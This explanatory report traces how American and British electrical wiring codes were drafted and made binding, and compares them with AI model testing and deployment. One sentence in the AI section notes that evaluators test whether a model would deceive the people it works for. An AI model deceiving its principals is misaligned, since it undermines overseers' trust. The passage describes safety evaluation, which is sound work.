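# How the electrical trades wrote binding safety codes, and whether AI engineers are doing the same

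## Electrical hazards, safety codes and the AI practices compared with them

An electrical safety code is a set of written rules for installing and working on electrical equipment so that it does not kill people or start fires. The best known in the United States is the National Electrical Code (NEC), which has covered the wiring inside buildings since 1897. Insurance, electrical and architectural organisations drafted it, and a private body, the National Fire Protection Association, has published it since 1911. It has the force of law in most of the country, although no legislature wrote it. People who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) models have more recently begun writing rules for their own work, also without a legislature, and the electrical trades have a long record of what it takes for such rules to change how people work.

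### How electricity injures

Current does its harm by passing through a body, by jumping a gap through the air, or by heating a wire until something near it catches fire. A shock occurs when a person completes a circuit, for instance by touching a live wire while also touching a metal pipe that runs into the ground. How bad it is depends on the amount of current, its path and how long it flows, according to NIOSH (2009), the US government's research institute for workplace safety, in a manual for students of the electrical trades. The manual lists the usual effects of a one-second shock at household voltages, in milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere, the unit of current):

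| Current through the body | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| 1 mA | Faint tingle |
| 5 mA | Slight shock; the average person can let go |
| 6–25 mA (women), 9–30 mA (men) | Pain and loss of muscle control; the person often cannot let go |
| 50–150 mA | Breathing stops; death is possible |
| 1,000–4,300 mA | The heart stops pumping; death is likely |
| 15,000 mA | Lowest current at which a typical fuse or circuit breaker cuts the supply |

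The last row surprises most people. A breaker protects the wire, and a current that can kill comes nowhere near tripping it.

Wet skin lets through far more current than dry skin at the same voltage. Current equals voltage divided by resistance, and NIOSH puts the resistance of dry skin at 100,000 ohms or more and that of wet skin at perhaps 1,000. At the 120 volts of an American socket, dry skin therefore lets through about 1.2 mA, which causes a tingle, and wet skin about 120 mA, which is in the range where breathing stops.

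Arcing is the bright discharge that occurs when current crosses a gap between conductors. The spark inside a light switch is a harmless example. In industrial equipment, an arc can reach 35,000°F. A 25,000-ampere arc exerts a force of about 480 pounds on the front of a person standing two feet away and throws droplets of molten copper or aluminium ten feet or more.

Overheated wire is the least noticeable of these hazards and the one that most worried fire insurers. Every wire has a maximum safe current, and the heat in it rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. In an example from NIOSH, someone replaces an old ceiling light with a device that draws more power. The branch wire to the light is thinner than the cable that feeds it. The breaker is sized for the thicker cable, so it does not trip, and the thin wire overheats inside the ceiling. An extension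 cord too thin for the tool it powers overheats in the same way.

A large part of the argument for having an electrical code is that people rely on wiring they cannot see. The NIOSH manual describes two deaths that illustrate this. A maintenance man working on a 277-volt light fixture removed the fuse from the black wire, since black is normally live and white normally neutral. An earlier installation mistake had reversed them, and the white wire killed him. In the other case, a technician died while servicing a furnace in the crawl space under a customer's house. The switch that supposedly controlled the furnace was off, but incorrect wiring let power through. An electrician who inspected the site afterwards called the wiring "haphazard and confusing". NIOSH also reasonably faults the lack of a simple circuit test in both cases. Still, both men were relying on a stranger's work, and a colour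 convention or a switch is only reliable if everyone who worked on the wiring earlier followed the same rule.

### How fast it spread

Thomas Edison's company opened the Pearl Street Station in lower Manhattan on 4 September 1882. It was the first commercial central power station in the United States, and after a month it supplied 59 customers and about 400 lamps, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. By 1884 it had more than 500 customers. Edison had by then licensed plants in Shamokin, Pennsylvania, and in several Massachusetts towns, and by the end of 1883 there were others in Milan, Amsterdam, Brussels and St Petersburg.

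The number of American plants that followed depends on what is counted. The country had more than 200 central generating plants by 1888 and essentially no agreed standards for getting their power to customers, according to *The National Electrical Code (NEC) and the National Electrical Safety Code (NESC)* (2016), a short history from IEEE, the main professional society of electrical engineers. That seems to be a count of the leading companies' stations, since Edison, Westinghouse and Thomson-Houston had 211 between them at the end of 1887. In February 1889 the Ann Arbor Register's *The Electricians*, reporting on a trade convention in Chicago, gave 5,747 "electric-light stations" and more than two million incandescent lamps. *Central Electric Light And Power Stations United States*, by Hopkins and Bond, reprints a federal count of only 3,620 central stations in 1902, including 815 municipal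 ones, so the 1889 figure almost certainly included the small plants that factories and hotels ran for themselves. The wider count may be the better one for safety purposes, because a hotel's private dynamo could start a fire as easily as a utility's.

The electrical workforce was just as new. The Census Bureau later estimated that the number of electricians grew from about 1,200 in 1880 to about 15,000 in 1890, so at least nine in ten of those working in 1890 had entered the trade within the decade. The 1900 census, the first to count electricians separately, found 50,717.

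Outdoors, the danger was easy to see. By 1886, more than 1,500 arc lights, which make light with a continuous electric arc and ran on high voltage, lit New York's streets, and companies hung the wires on poles because trenches cost far more, according to a CUNY history of the city. In October 1889, a Western Union lineman, John Feeks, died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the high-voltage alternating-current arc lights off, as History News Network recounts, and told the companies to repair their lines. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* lists six New York deaths in the five weeks ending with Feeks's. Brown was campaigning against alternating current with help from Edison's company, so the selection deserves some suspicion. Edison's *Dangers of Electric Lighting* attributes the city's record to its having more wires per square mile than any other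 city, but Edison also had a rival system to sell.

An order to repair bad wires does not define a good wire. Several bodies had written installation rules, and by 1896, when a conference met to merge them, at least five sets were in use, often in conflict.

### Inside the building and outside it

The merged code, the NEC of 1897, covered wiring inside buildings and did little to protect linemen. In 1913 the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, began a separate code, the National Electrical Safety Code (NESC). Sources give dates from 1914 to 1916 for its first edition. The NESC covers generating stations, substations, overhead and buried lines and communications cables, and it includes rules for how crews must work on them. IEEE now publishes it.

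The border between the two codes is the service point, where the utility's system ends and the customer's begins. For an ordinary house that is often the meter. Johnston (2022), in *Applying Codes Effectively*, calls it a "moving target" because the utility often decides where it lies and sometimes moves it up the street. A factory owner can then acquire overhead lines that a utility built to the NESC, and an inspector has to judge them by the NEC. Johnston, then head of codes at the electrical contractors' trade association, describes the NEC as mostly prescriptive, meaning that it specifies materials and measurements, and the NESC as performance-based, meaning that it sets the result an installation must achieve and leaves more of the method to the engineer.

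### One kitchen socket

People use "code", "standard", "law", "licence" and "listing" loosely, but the differences matter in the rest of this report. Suppose a homeowner wants a new socket beside the kitchen sink.

The NEC is the code that governs the installation. For a countertop, it requires a 20-ampere circuit, wire thick enough to carry that current, and a ground-fault circuit interrupter. This device protects a person at the sink from a dangerous shock, which the breaker cannot do. The interrupter compares the current going out with the current coming back and cuts the supply when the two differ by about 5 mA, roughly the level at which a person can still let go.

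A technical standard deals with narrower matters than a code, such as how to build a socket and how to test it for heat and wear. UL Standards & Engagement's *Relationship between codes and standards* explains that a code cannot readily cover methods and materials in precise detail, so it relies on standards that do. The two categories overlap, though. NIST's glossary entry *Code* defines a code as a kind of standard, either a very broad one or one "suitable for adoption into law".

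The listing is a testing laboratory's published statement that this model of socket passed its tests. It does not show whether the electrician connected the socket properly. A licence is a government's permission for a person to do electrical work for pay. Licensing rules vary by state and sometimes by city.

The NEC is a model code with no legal force until a state, county or town adopts it, as IEEE's *National electric code* explains. A local official then enforces it through permits and inspections. The NESC can also be made law, as in Texas, which requires its electric utilities to follow it, according to *National Electrical Safety Code*, a page from the state's transport department, TxDOT.

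A careful electrician can follow the NEC even in a town that never adopted it, and adoption doesn't stop a licensed electrician from installing a listed socket badly. A code is only a set of written rules. It becomes binding when breaking it has consequences that the person doing the work cannot easily avoid, and a statute is just one way to create those consequences.

### Training, testing and releasing an AI model

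The AI models discussed here are large computer programs that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Engineers train these models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They run a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, then on practice tasks, while an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. The engineers choose the data and the goals, but they cannot predict everything the model will do from the finished numbers.

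So they test it with evaluations, or evals, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give the model hacking exercises to see whether it could help a criminal, or put it in a simulated office to see whether it deceives the people it works for. Deployment means making the model available for use, to the public or only to a company's staff. Internal use counts because a model with access to a company's computers can do damage there before any customer sees it.

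Most of this work happens at the companies that build the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where researchers and software engineers train, test and release them. Third-party evaluators, including non-profits such as METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do some of the testing. Engineers do not need a licence for any of this work.

AI engineering partly resembles wiring. In both trades, customers depend on work they cannot inspect, and the people who understand the hazard best have something to sell. But 100 mA across the chest is dangerous regardless of place or time, so a rule based on it stays valid. An eval samples a model's behaviour under certain conditions, and the next model, or the same one with different tools and instructions, may behave differently. So far, people writing a code for AI have no equivalent of the table of currents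 to base it on.

The comparison concerns whether the people who evaluate and deploy AI models have written codes in the sense that electricians have the NEC, and what made the electrical codes binding. Possible explanations are insurance, utilities' refusal to connect buildings, law, licensing, loan terms, and liability in court.

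## How the first American wiring code was drafted and what its rules said

Fire insurers, also called underwriters, wrote the first American rules for electric wiring because they paid for fire damage. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association through which insurers set common rules, issued requirements for electric lighting in 1881 and 1882, while Edison's company was still building the Pearl Street Station. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), a short history by a former secretary of the code committee, reports that 23 of the 65 New England mills insured by the Factory Mutual companies soon had electrical fires.

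The companies that sold electricity had to follow these rules and wanted to help write them. In February 1890 their trade association, the National Electric Light Association, appointed a committee to do this. The fullest account of what followed is a paper that Captain William Brophy read six years later to the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, whose minutes record the speeches almost word for word. Brophy knew both sides because he had once travelled from town to town teaching people how to run wires safely, had helped write some of the existing rules, and by 1896 represented the light companies.

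### The bureau that met once

In August 1890 the association's committee met the insurers at a hotel in Cape May, New Jersey. Delegates came from fourteen insurance organisations, which represented a hundred or more companies, and from the leading makers of electrical equipment. They founded the National Electric Insurance Bureau to reconcile the two industries. A small subcommittee collected the rules that insurance boards and the more careful light companies already used, and added rules for new equipment. It finished in 1891, and the light association and insurers' associations across the country adopted the rules.

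The bureau's president never called it together again. The insurers kept amending the rules, and Brophy complained that the electrical companies no longer had any part in writing or changing them. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but William McDevitt, of Philadelphia's board of fire underwriters, supported his account. McDevitt had been at Cape May and recalled that the bureau had chosen an insurance man to lead it. He later suggested to a new association of electrical inspectors that it invite the lighting companies, and some of its members opposed the idea.

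The light companies could not rely on rules of their own. James Ayer, another of their delegates, told the conference that the association had written rules about eight years earlier but could not get everybody to observe them.

According to the minutes, each delegate received a pamphlet containing five sets of rules, three American and two British. The American ones came from the light association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters and the Factory Mutuals. Histories usually put the number of rival codes by this time at five, and Earley describes five American codes, all incompatible, but the minutes suggest a different count. Other American rulebooks certainly existed, since Pittsburgh printed a manual for its own inspectors, and in New York City five separate bureaus passed judgement on electrical work.

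The three American texts in the pamphlet also derived from the draft of 1890–91. William Merrill, the National Board's delegate and the founder of what became Underwriters Laboratories, noticed that the italics in his board's column marked the words it had added to the light association's version. The conference was largely merging different versions of one text. Some of the differences mattered, though. For one heavy size of wire, two of the codes allowed 175 amperes and the National Board's allowed 218, and an electrician could not tell from the tables why they differed.

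### Who came to New York in March 1896

The conference met on 18 and 19 March 1896 in the hall of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in New York. According to the minutes, a committee of the light association, under William Hammer, sent the invitations and paid the expenses, though Earley credits Francis Crocker, a Columbia professor, with organising the conference. The attendance list has 23 entries for 22 people, because Brophy appears twice, once for the light companies and once for the fire engineers.

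| Interest | Who attended | People |
|---|---|---|
| Electric light companies | Hammer, Brophy, Ayer, Smith and Wilmerding, for the National Electric Light Association | 5 |
| Fire insurers | Merrill, Fitzgerald, French and McDevitt, from four insurers' bodies | 4 |
| Equipment makers | Greene and Wirt of General Electric, Scott of Westinghouse | 3 |
| Telegraph and telephone companies | Jones of Postal Telegraph, Brown of Western Union, Woodbury of American Bell | 3 |
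| Street railways | Ford | 1 |
| Architects | Stone | 1 |
| Electrical engineers' society | Crocker | 1 |
| City government | Mead, of Pittsburgh's Bureau of Electricity | 1 |
| No body listed | Kennelly, Jenks and Johnson | 3 |

The list contains no delegate from a labour union, although electricians had had a national union since 1891. The conference's list of further bodies to invite named four engineering societies and the National Master Builders' Association, but again no union. In the discussion, delegates mentioned electrical workers mostly as a cause of bad work. Brophy described men in Boston who did wiring for less than it cost to do properly and hid it from the inspectors. E. A. Fitzgerald, who represented an association of insurers' electrical inspectors, blamed faulty lamp sockets on inexperienced installers. The people who wrote the code were engineers, inspectors and managers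 who knew the work well.

Alfred Stone, the architects' delegate, asked whether companies with goods to sell belonged in a permanent rule-making body. "The moral force of what we do depends on whom we represent," he said. The conference decided that equipment makers could speak at later meetings but could not vote on rules. Stone said a manufacturer's delegate had argued for this most strongly in committee. The distinction was not clear-cut. Francis Jones pointed out that his telegraph company manufactured nothing, and Hammer answered that it was still a commercial enterprise. Yet the light association, whose members sold electricity, kept its vote.

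A committee of seven would prepare the text. The light companies, the street railways, the architects and the electrical engineers each had one seat, and the insurers had three. Merrill himself had asked for one of those three, arguing that a separate seat for the insurers' inspectors would help the project. He was probably right, since most inspectors already used the insurers' code. Hammer later joined as an eighth member because he chaired the conference.

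### Old stock, expensive wire and commandments

C. H. Wilmerding, the president of the light association, made the commercial case for a single code. He ran power stations, and inspectors often advised him to throw out a large stock of material because it no longer passed under changed rules. He thought nobody could write a rule that would last twenty years, so he wanted a standing subcommittee with power to alter the rules from time to time. He wanted buyers to know whose decision counted.

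Other delegates worried about cost. Jones warned that very high standards would bring the business to a standstill, as he believed the British Board of Trade had done in London, and that insurers would have no premiums to collect if nobody put in wires. Stone said that many people would have electricity at home if hiding the wires in the walls were not almost prohibitively expensive.

W. J. Jenks, who had helped write the 1890–91 draft, objected instead to the rules' length and tone. He wanted a series of "insurance commandments", each beginning "Thou shalt not". He thought the code should condemn bad practice and leave others to teach good practice, and he expected it to become shorter as wiremen learned their trade. His argument has merit, because a prohibition leaves the engineer free to find any safe method and a short list is easier to remember.

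Most of the delegates' stories from the field supported the opposite view. Ayer said that inspectors in St. Louis had insisted on glass or porcelain tubes wherever wires passed through brewery walls, and that the brewery workers always broke them. Merrill replied that another clause already provided for iron pipe in rough places. He was right, but the local inspectors had read one rule literally and missed the other. Brophy had written a rule that called for a switch near the point where wires enter a building. Boston's inspectors applied it to underground supplies, so the switches went into cellars where firemen could not reach them, and some had to be removed. Charles Scott of Westinghouse concluded that rules had to be full and explicit if inspectors in small towns were going to interpret them.

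The published code was closer to Scott's view. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 is mostly a list of things a wireman "must" do, with some prohibitions. Smaller print under many rules offers advice, including directions for building a fuse cabinet and a recipe for soldering fluid. Brophy's troublesome rule requires the switch to be in a "readily accessible place" as well as near the entrance. Jenks would have recognised the ban on taking light or power from trolley wires "under any pretense" outside a railway's own cars, car houses and power stations. Frank Ford, on behalf of the street railways, had asked for an exception for a ferry house and amusement parks, but did not get it.

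### From argument to rule

The longest technical argument concerned conduit, the tube that holds wires inside a wall. Insurers' rules called for tubes with an insulating lining, and Stone complained that this tied builders to two or three patented products. Several delegates thought that good insulated wire in plain iron pipe was enough. Harrison Smith cited the Dakota, a New York apartment building wired in zinc tube about twelve years earlier, where electricians knew of no more than half a dozen outlets that had needed attention. Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer, asked why insulated wire could lie in bare metal pipe for a hundred miles under the streets but not inside a house.

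Examples of poor work that had survived did not persuade Merrill. He knew of two high-voltage wires that had run for eight years under the same metal staples, and nobody would recommend that. His practical objection was that the rough edges inside a cut pipe could scrape the insulation off a wire as a workman pulled it through, and that an inspector could not see the damage afterwards. Currents escaping to metalwork were already the most common cause of burn-outs in his board's records.

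The 1897 code was a compromise. It let builders use the plain iron or steel pipe they wanted if the inside was smooth, free of burrs and coated against rust. In return, it required the wire in such pipe to have an extra fibrous covering, at least 1/32 of an inch thick and tough enough to survive being dragged through.

Kennelly had a clearer success with the insulation test. The rules set a minimum electrical resistance between a building's wiring and the ground, so that little current could leak away. Larger installations had lower minimums because they have more wire to leak from. Kennelly said the American figures, unlike the European ones, followed no visible principle, and he asked for them to be smoothed out. In the 1897 table, the minimum in ohms is always 20 million divided by the current in amperes, which gives 4,000,000 ohms for a 5-ampere installation, 2,000,000 for 10 amperes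 and 200,000 for 100 amperes.

Kennelly did not get the rule he wanted on transformers, which reduce the street line's voltage from about 2,000 volts to the 50 or 100 volts used in a house. If the insulation inside a transformer fails, the street voltage can reach a lamp socket. Brophy reported one death from this in Boston and another in nearby Winchester. Kennelly proposed connecting the house side of every transformer to the ground, to keep the house wires from reaching a deadly voltage. Ayer feared that this would put extra strain on the insulation, and recommended an automatic cut-out that he had designed and used at home for five years. The 1897 code requires neither. Its rules on transformers mainly keep them out of buildings and away from walls, which protects well against fire. Three of the seven drafters were insurers, so they may well have found it easier to agree on fire than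 on shock, though the engineers also disagreed about how to prevent shocks.

### From draft to published code

The conference planned to meet again in June 1896, and Hammer suggested sending a few hundred copies of the comparative pamphlet to manufacturers for criticism. According to Earley, the committee went further, sending its draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and met to settle the text after receiving their comments.

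The conference then voted unanimously to recommend the code to the bodies that had sent delegates. The first edition lists nine of them: the architects, the electrical engineers, the mechanical engineers, the street railways, the fire engineers, the light companies and three insurers' organisations. These bodies had not yet acted on the recommendation, but two years later the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1899 reported that all nine had approved it.

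The light companies had won a place in the drafting, but the insurers still published the first edition, and its cover describes the contents as the rules and requirements of the National Board of Fire Underwriters. The insurers' role mattered because the conference had no power over anyone. When the delegates discussed what to call their new body, E. V. French of the Factory Mutuals favoured "conference" because nobody was compelled to carry out its rulings. Merrill said that people in many parts of the country broke every clause of the existing rules every day.

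The 1897 edition has 72 rules. Eleven cover power stations, two cover outdoor lines and transformers, and 26 cover wiring inside buildings. The rest cover the construction of wires and fittings, ships, and a few miscellaneous matters such as telephone lines. Many rules allow exceptions with the local inspection department's permission, often in writing. Inspectors could accept sensible departures this way, and an owner with written permission could show it to the next inspector.

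### One wire and its fuse

The rules on wire size and fuses best show how the code worked. A fuse is a metal strip that melts and breaks the circuit when too much current flows. It protects the wire beyond it, so it has to be sized to match that wire.

In 1896 the delegates spent most of a morning discussing how poorly fuses worked. McDevitt had tested good ones that carried 75 per cent more than their rating for fifteen or twenty minutes. C. J. H. Woodbury had heard of a fuse marked 50 amperes that carried 140 for more than six months. The marks also had no agreed meaning. To electric light companies, a five-ampere fuse was one that carried five amperes safely, while on battery circuits it was one that melted at about five. Jones had recently asked an attendant in Chicago what the "50" on a fuse meant, and the attendant said fifty lights, though it meant fifty amperes.

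Ayer opposed setting up a special committee to invent a better fuse because he thought no committee would succeed. Kennelly saw that a committee could instead state exactly what a fuse had to do, in terms an inspector could enforce, and that good manufacturers would then make one that complied.

The wire needed an exact limit too. Kennelly had measured how much different currents heated different wires. His test of safety was whether a person could keep a hand closed around the wire, which is possible up to about 50°C. By that test, a wire in a 30°C room could warm by 20°C. The older American tables allowed a rise of only about 10°C, and the National Board's allowed about 14°C.

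The insurers themselves had loosened the limit. Merrill explained that his board had raised the figure for the thin wire called No. 14 from 10 amperes to 12 because this allowed a cheaper and safer layout, with one fuse for a whole branch of lamps and none in the ceiling where the lamp cords were attached. The board then checked the new values by experiment. Boston's Edison company, by contrast, had opposed letting builders use thinner wire. It granted that the sizes in the tables were a little large for the current, but said customers almost always added lamps later and held the company responsible for poor service.

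The 1897 code adopted Merrill's position on No. 14 wire. These are some of its limits, in amperes. A higher American wire gauge number means a thinner wire.

| Wire size | Rubber-covered | Weatherproof |
|---|---|---|
| No. 14 | 12 | 16 |
| No. 12 | 17 | 23 |
| No. 10 | 24 | 32 |
| No. 6 | 46 | 65 |

According to a note, the drafters gave rubber-covered wire the lower limit because heat slowly ruins rubber, not because they feared it would catch fire. The new limit for the heavy wire on which the old codes had disagreed was 210 amperes with rubber covering, a little below the National Board's 218.

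The code also bars wire thinner than No. 14 from general use. A fuse's rating may not exceed the limit the table gives for the wire it protects. The maker must stamp each fuse with about 80 per cent of the greatest current it can carry indefinitely, so a fuse stamped 12 will carry 15 amperes indefinitely and one stamped 24 will carry 30.

Suppose the 12-ampere fuse on a No. 14 wire keeps blowing, and the owner replaces it with a 24-ampere fuse, the right size for No. 10 wire. The heat a wire gives off each second equals the square of the current times the wire's resistance, and a metre of No. 14 copper has a resistance of about 0.0083 ohms. Each metre therefore gives off about 1.9 watts at 15 amperes (15 × 15 × 0.0083) and about 7.5 watts at 30 amperes (30 × 30 × 0.0083).

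| Steady current in No. 14 wire | Where it comes from | Heat per metre | Rough wire temperature in a 30°C room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 A | The code's limit | 1.2 W | 44°C |
| 15 A | The most a 12-ampere fuse will carry | 1.9 W | 52°C |
| 30 A | The most a 24-ampere fuse will carry | 7.5 W | 120°C |

These temperatures are estimates based on the older tables, in which 10 amperes warmed this wire by about 10°C, and they assume that the temperature rise is proportional to the heat produced. The last figure could easily be off by ten or twenty degrees. Even so, with the correct fuse the wire stays close to the hottest a hand can bear, while with the wrong one it passes the boiling point of water, which Kennelly considered the highest temperature any wire should ever reach.

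Another rule requires a fuse or circuit breaker wherever the wire becomes thinner, unless the one protecting the thicker wire is small enough to protect the thinner wire too. It addresses the fault in the ceiling light described earlier, whose thin branch wire overheated because the breaker was sized for the thicker cable.

### What an inspector could see

An inspector could check the fuse rule in a few seconds by comparing the size of the wire and the number on the fuse with the code's table. He did not need to turn on the current, measure a temperature or know any physics, because the drafters had already worked out the physics and put the results in the table. Two inspectors looking at the same fuse box would reach the same answer, and an electrician could find it himself before the inspection.

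The delegates understood the value of rules that an inspector could check, because some of the old rules were hard to check. One required switches to have enough capacity "to prevent heating". Jones described an inspector trying to decide whether a switch rated by its maker at 50 amperes met the rule, and asked, "How is he going to get current enough to warm it up?" Merrill, who was in charge of inspections, wanted the rules to give inspectors as few duties as possible.

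So the 1897 code moved much of the difficulty from the building to the factory. A switch must still not heat unduly, but it must also be marked, where the mark will always be visible, with its maker's name and the current and voltage it was designed for. Each length of conduit must carry the maker's name or initials where inspectors can readily see them. Motors need a plate giving voltage, current and speed. Many of the rules for work on site are distances that anyone can check with a ruler. For example, exposed low-voltage wires in a dry room must be at least two and a half inches apart and half an inch from the wall, with a support about every four and a half feet.

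Some requirements could not take this form. Rubber insulation had to keep a high resistance after two weeks under water at 70°F and three days in lime water. Merrill pointed out that a man in Racine, Wisconsin, could not tell from that rule whether the wire in his stock met it. His board therefore tested samples from around the country and published the names of wires that passed. Stone objected that the list amounted to a guarantee for certain manufacturers and that nothing ensured they would keep up their quality. The conference voted to remove the list, but the 1897 edition still includes about thirty brands of approved wire, so the publishers evidently needed it.

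A visual check also showed the wiring only as it was on the day of the visit, however the rules were worded. Jenks said insurers seldom heard when a building's electrician extended a branch, or when an owner doubled the current by replacing lamps with others twice as bright. Jones and Kennelly suggested making fuse holders that would accept only the right size of fuse, but the first edition did not require them.

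### Keeping the code up to date

Wilmerding's wish for a body that would change the rules in an orderly way came true quickly. The 1899 edition has 80 rules, and all eight of the added ones concern wires and fittings, where products were changing fastest. It also raises the upper limit of one class of high-voltage wiring from 3,000 to 3,500 volts. The list of approved fittings had moved into a supplement that the insurers planned to revise every three months, so a new brand of switch could be approved within a season, while the rule on how to install it stayed the same until the next edition.

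The National Fire Protection Association took over sponsorship of the code in 1911, when the previous sponsor, the insurers' inspectors' association, dissolved. Committees kept adding rules, and by the 1930s the original order, which followed the current from the power station to the street and into the building, no longer suited a code used mainly for buildings. In 1937 the committee put the general rules, which apply to almost every job, in the opening chapters and the rules for particular equipment and situations after them. An electrician could then start from the general requirement and look for anything that changed it.

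The code now comes out every three years. Anyone can propose a change. Panels of specialists consider the proposals for their parts of the text, the public can comment, and a correlating committee keeps the parts consistent. Earley puts the number of members and alternates at more than 500. The fixed timetable gives manufacturers and contractors the warning that Wilmerding lacked, but a rule for a new hazard has to wait for the next edition unless the committee issues an amendment sooner.

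The code grew from 64 pages in its first edition to 901 in the 2020 edition, although Jenks had predicted that the rules would shrink as the trade matured.

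## The British wiring rules and how they worked without being law

British engineers published wiring rules fifteen years before the American code of 1897, and no fire insurer sat on the committee that wrote them. The Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed the committee on 11 May 1882 to look into fires from electric lighting, and the rules are dated 21 June. The Society later became the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE), which merged into the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) in 2006. British electricians still follow the rules, now in their eighteenth edition, although Parliament has never made them compulsory for all wiring.

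### The rules of 1882

The Society's *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks* lists 18 committee members. Eight were Fellows of the Royal Society, including the physicist Sir William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. R. E. Crompton and Alexander Siemens belonged to firms that made electrical equipment. The list includes no wiremen. The Society, like the delegates in New York later, blamed the danger mainly on "ignorance and inexperience" among people who supplied and fitted the equipment. Its chief remedy was to have skilled electricians supervise the work.

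Of the 21 rules in the printed text, six cover dynamos, eleven cover wires, two cover lamps and two cover shock. The dynamo rules were needed because a building with electric light often had its own generator. The IET's *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations* counts 19 rules and divides them differently. It may rely on another printing, since the Society circulated an altered version in 1883.

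The Society called fuses "of the very essence of safety" and required them to melt before any part of the circuit passed 150°F (about 66°C). In ordinary use the wire had to stay much cooler, and a note warned that if it felt warm at all, it was too thin. But the Society gave no table matching wire sizes to currents, so electricians had to work out the right size themselves. Inspectors could not check it by reading a number off the fuse, as American inspectors could after 1897.

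The 1882 rules relied on testing. The drafters noted that leaking electricity, unlike gas, has no smell, and urged owners to test their wires often with instruments. The rules also went further than the American ones in protecting people from shock. Nobody inside a building was to be exposed to an alternating-current shock of more than 60 volts, and no two points in a room could differ by more than 200 volts. Other rules banned using gas or water pipes to complete a circuit and required hard casing wherever rats or mice might gnaw the wires.

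### Insurers with their own rules

The Phoenix Fire Office, a London insurer, had already published wiring rules in February 1882, as an appendix to a report by Musgrave Heaphy. *The Electric Light and the Insurance Companies*, a newspaper item in New Zealand's online archive Papers Past, described the Society's rules that autumn as guidance for insurers. If the rules were meant to guide insurers, they failed to do so for a long time.

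Insurers preferred their own rules and could charge more for installations that didn't follow them. In an 1888 letter preserved by Papers Past, Heaphy told a lighting company that a well-made installation that followed "the fire rules", probably the Phoenix's, was allowed without any extra insurance charge. He wrote that a badly made one made a building "extremely hazardous".

By 1899 at least 26 sets of rules were in use in Britain, according to the IET. A contractor wiring a house had to know the supply company's rules as well as those of the householder's insurer. The IEE sought the insurers' acceptance before its third edition in 1897 but had little success, because they did not recognise its authority. By the seventh edition in 1916, more than 50 insurers had adopted its rules. The IET credits the Institution's growing stature. That explanation is flattering, and contractors' complaints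 about conflicting rules probably helped too. The IEE took 34 years to win the insurers' support, which the American code had because insurers published it themselves.

### The power to refuse a connection

A supply company had more direct power over a householder, because it could refuse to connect the house. A 1915 licence in the New Zealand Gazette's *Electricity Regulations* turned this power into a duty by forbidding the council that ran the local supply to connect a building unless it was reasonably satisfied with the wiring. The licence also capped the current in any wire at the figure in the British IEE's rules, which gave a limit set by a private society in London legal force in New Zealand.

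In Britain, the Electricity Supply Regulations 1937 worked in a similar way. *Defective electrical wiring*, a minister's answer to Parliament recorded in Hansard in the early 1980s, explains two of them. Regulation 26 barred an electricity board from supplying a customer unless the board was satisfied that the customer's installation would not leak current. Regulation 27(a) let a board refuse or cut off the supply if an installation fell short of certain requirements, and complying with the IEE's rules was enough to meet them. Regulation 27(a) did not cover places with their own electrical regulations, such as factories, mines and quarries.

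It was not illegal in itself to depart from the IEE's rules, but an owner who did so had to persuade the board that the wiring was safe. If the electrician had followed the rules, the owner did not have to prove its safety. Lawyers call this a "deemed-to-satisfy" provision.

The supply regulations of 1988, which replaced those of 1937, stated that an installation that complied with the IEE's rules counted as safe. They originally specified the fifteenth edition, so the Institution's publication of a sixteenth in 1991 did not on its own change the legal test. Under the current regulations, which date from 2002, the company that owns the local network can order a customer to repair dangerous wiring, and can disconnect the customer if the repair is not made. It can disconnect at once if safety justifies it, and the customer can take a dispute to the government.

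Contracts could have a similar effect. If a client's specification required work to follow the IEE's rules, a contractor who ignored them was in breach and risked not getting paid.

### A voluntary code as evidence

In workplaces, the law imposes duties and mostly leaves employers to decide how to meet them. The Electricity at Work Regulations 1989, in force from 1 April 1990, require employers, employees and self-employed people to prevent danger from the electrical systems they control. Some duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which lets an employer weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. Others are absolute, including the duty to make electrical connections sound. Gundry, in *Statutory and non-statutory documents applicable to the electrical industry*, explains that the wiring rules are not law but that following them is likely to satisfy the 1989 regulations.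 Following them does not guarantee compliance, since a pub, for example, may have to meet extra requirements.

Suppose a worker is hurt because nobody earthed a machine's metal case and it became live. A prosecutor has to show that the employer broke the 1989 regulations, and a breach of the wiring rules is only evidence of that. The employer can argue that it took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence. Certificates showing that the wiring met the rules when it was new, and that a competent person has tested it since, would support that defence. An employer who had ignored the rules would have to show that some other method was as safe.

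The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the regulations, told inspectors in its instructions, *The electricity at work regulations 1989*, that the regulations required only what was already normal in the best-run organisations. It also advised that exposed live conductors or missing earthing could justify a notice prohibiting use of the equipment. The law in effect held every employer to what careful employers already did, and the wiring rules were the obvious written account of that practice.

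In October 1992 the IEE and the British Standards Institution agreed to make the sixteenth edition of the wiring rules a British Standard, BS 7671. That gave it official recognition without making it law. In February 1994 a member of Parliament asked how the government would ensure that only qualified people advised electricity customers on wiring. The minister had no plans to do so and replied that BS 7671 was already well established and well known in the trade (Hansard, 1994).

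### Registers and grades

This system worked worst in private homes. The 1989 regulations covered paid electrical work there, but HSE inspectors could not enter unless work was under way. HSE told them to inspect home wiring only as part of an accident investigation, and to stay out of disputes between householders and contractors.

Householders could look for a contractor on a voluntary register. The NICEIC, a body founded in 1956 that assesses electrical firms and inspects samples of their work, ran the largest. But anyone could set up as an electrician without joining one.

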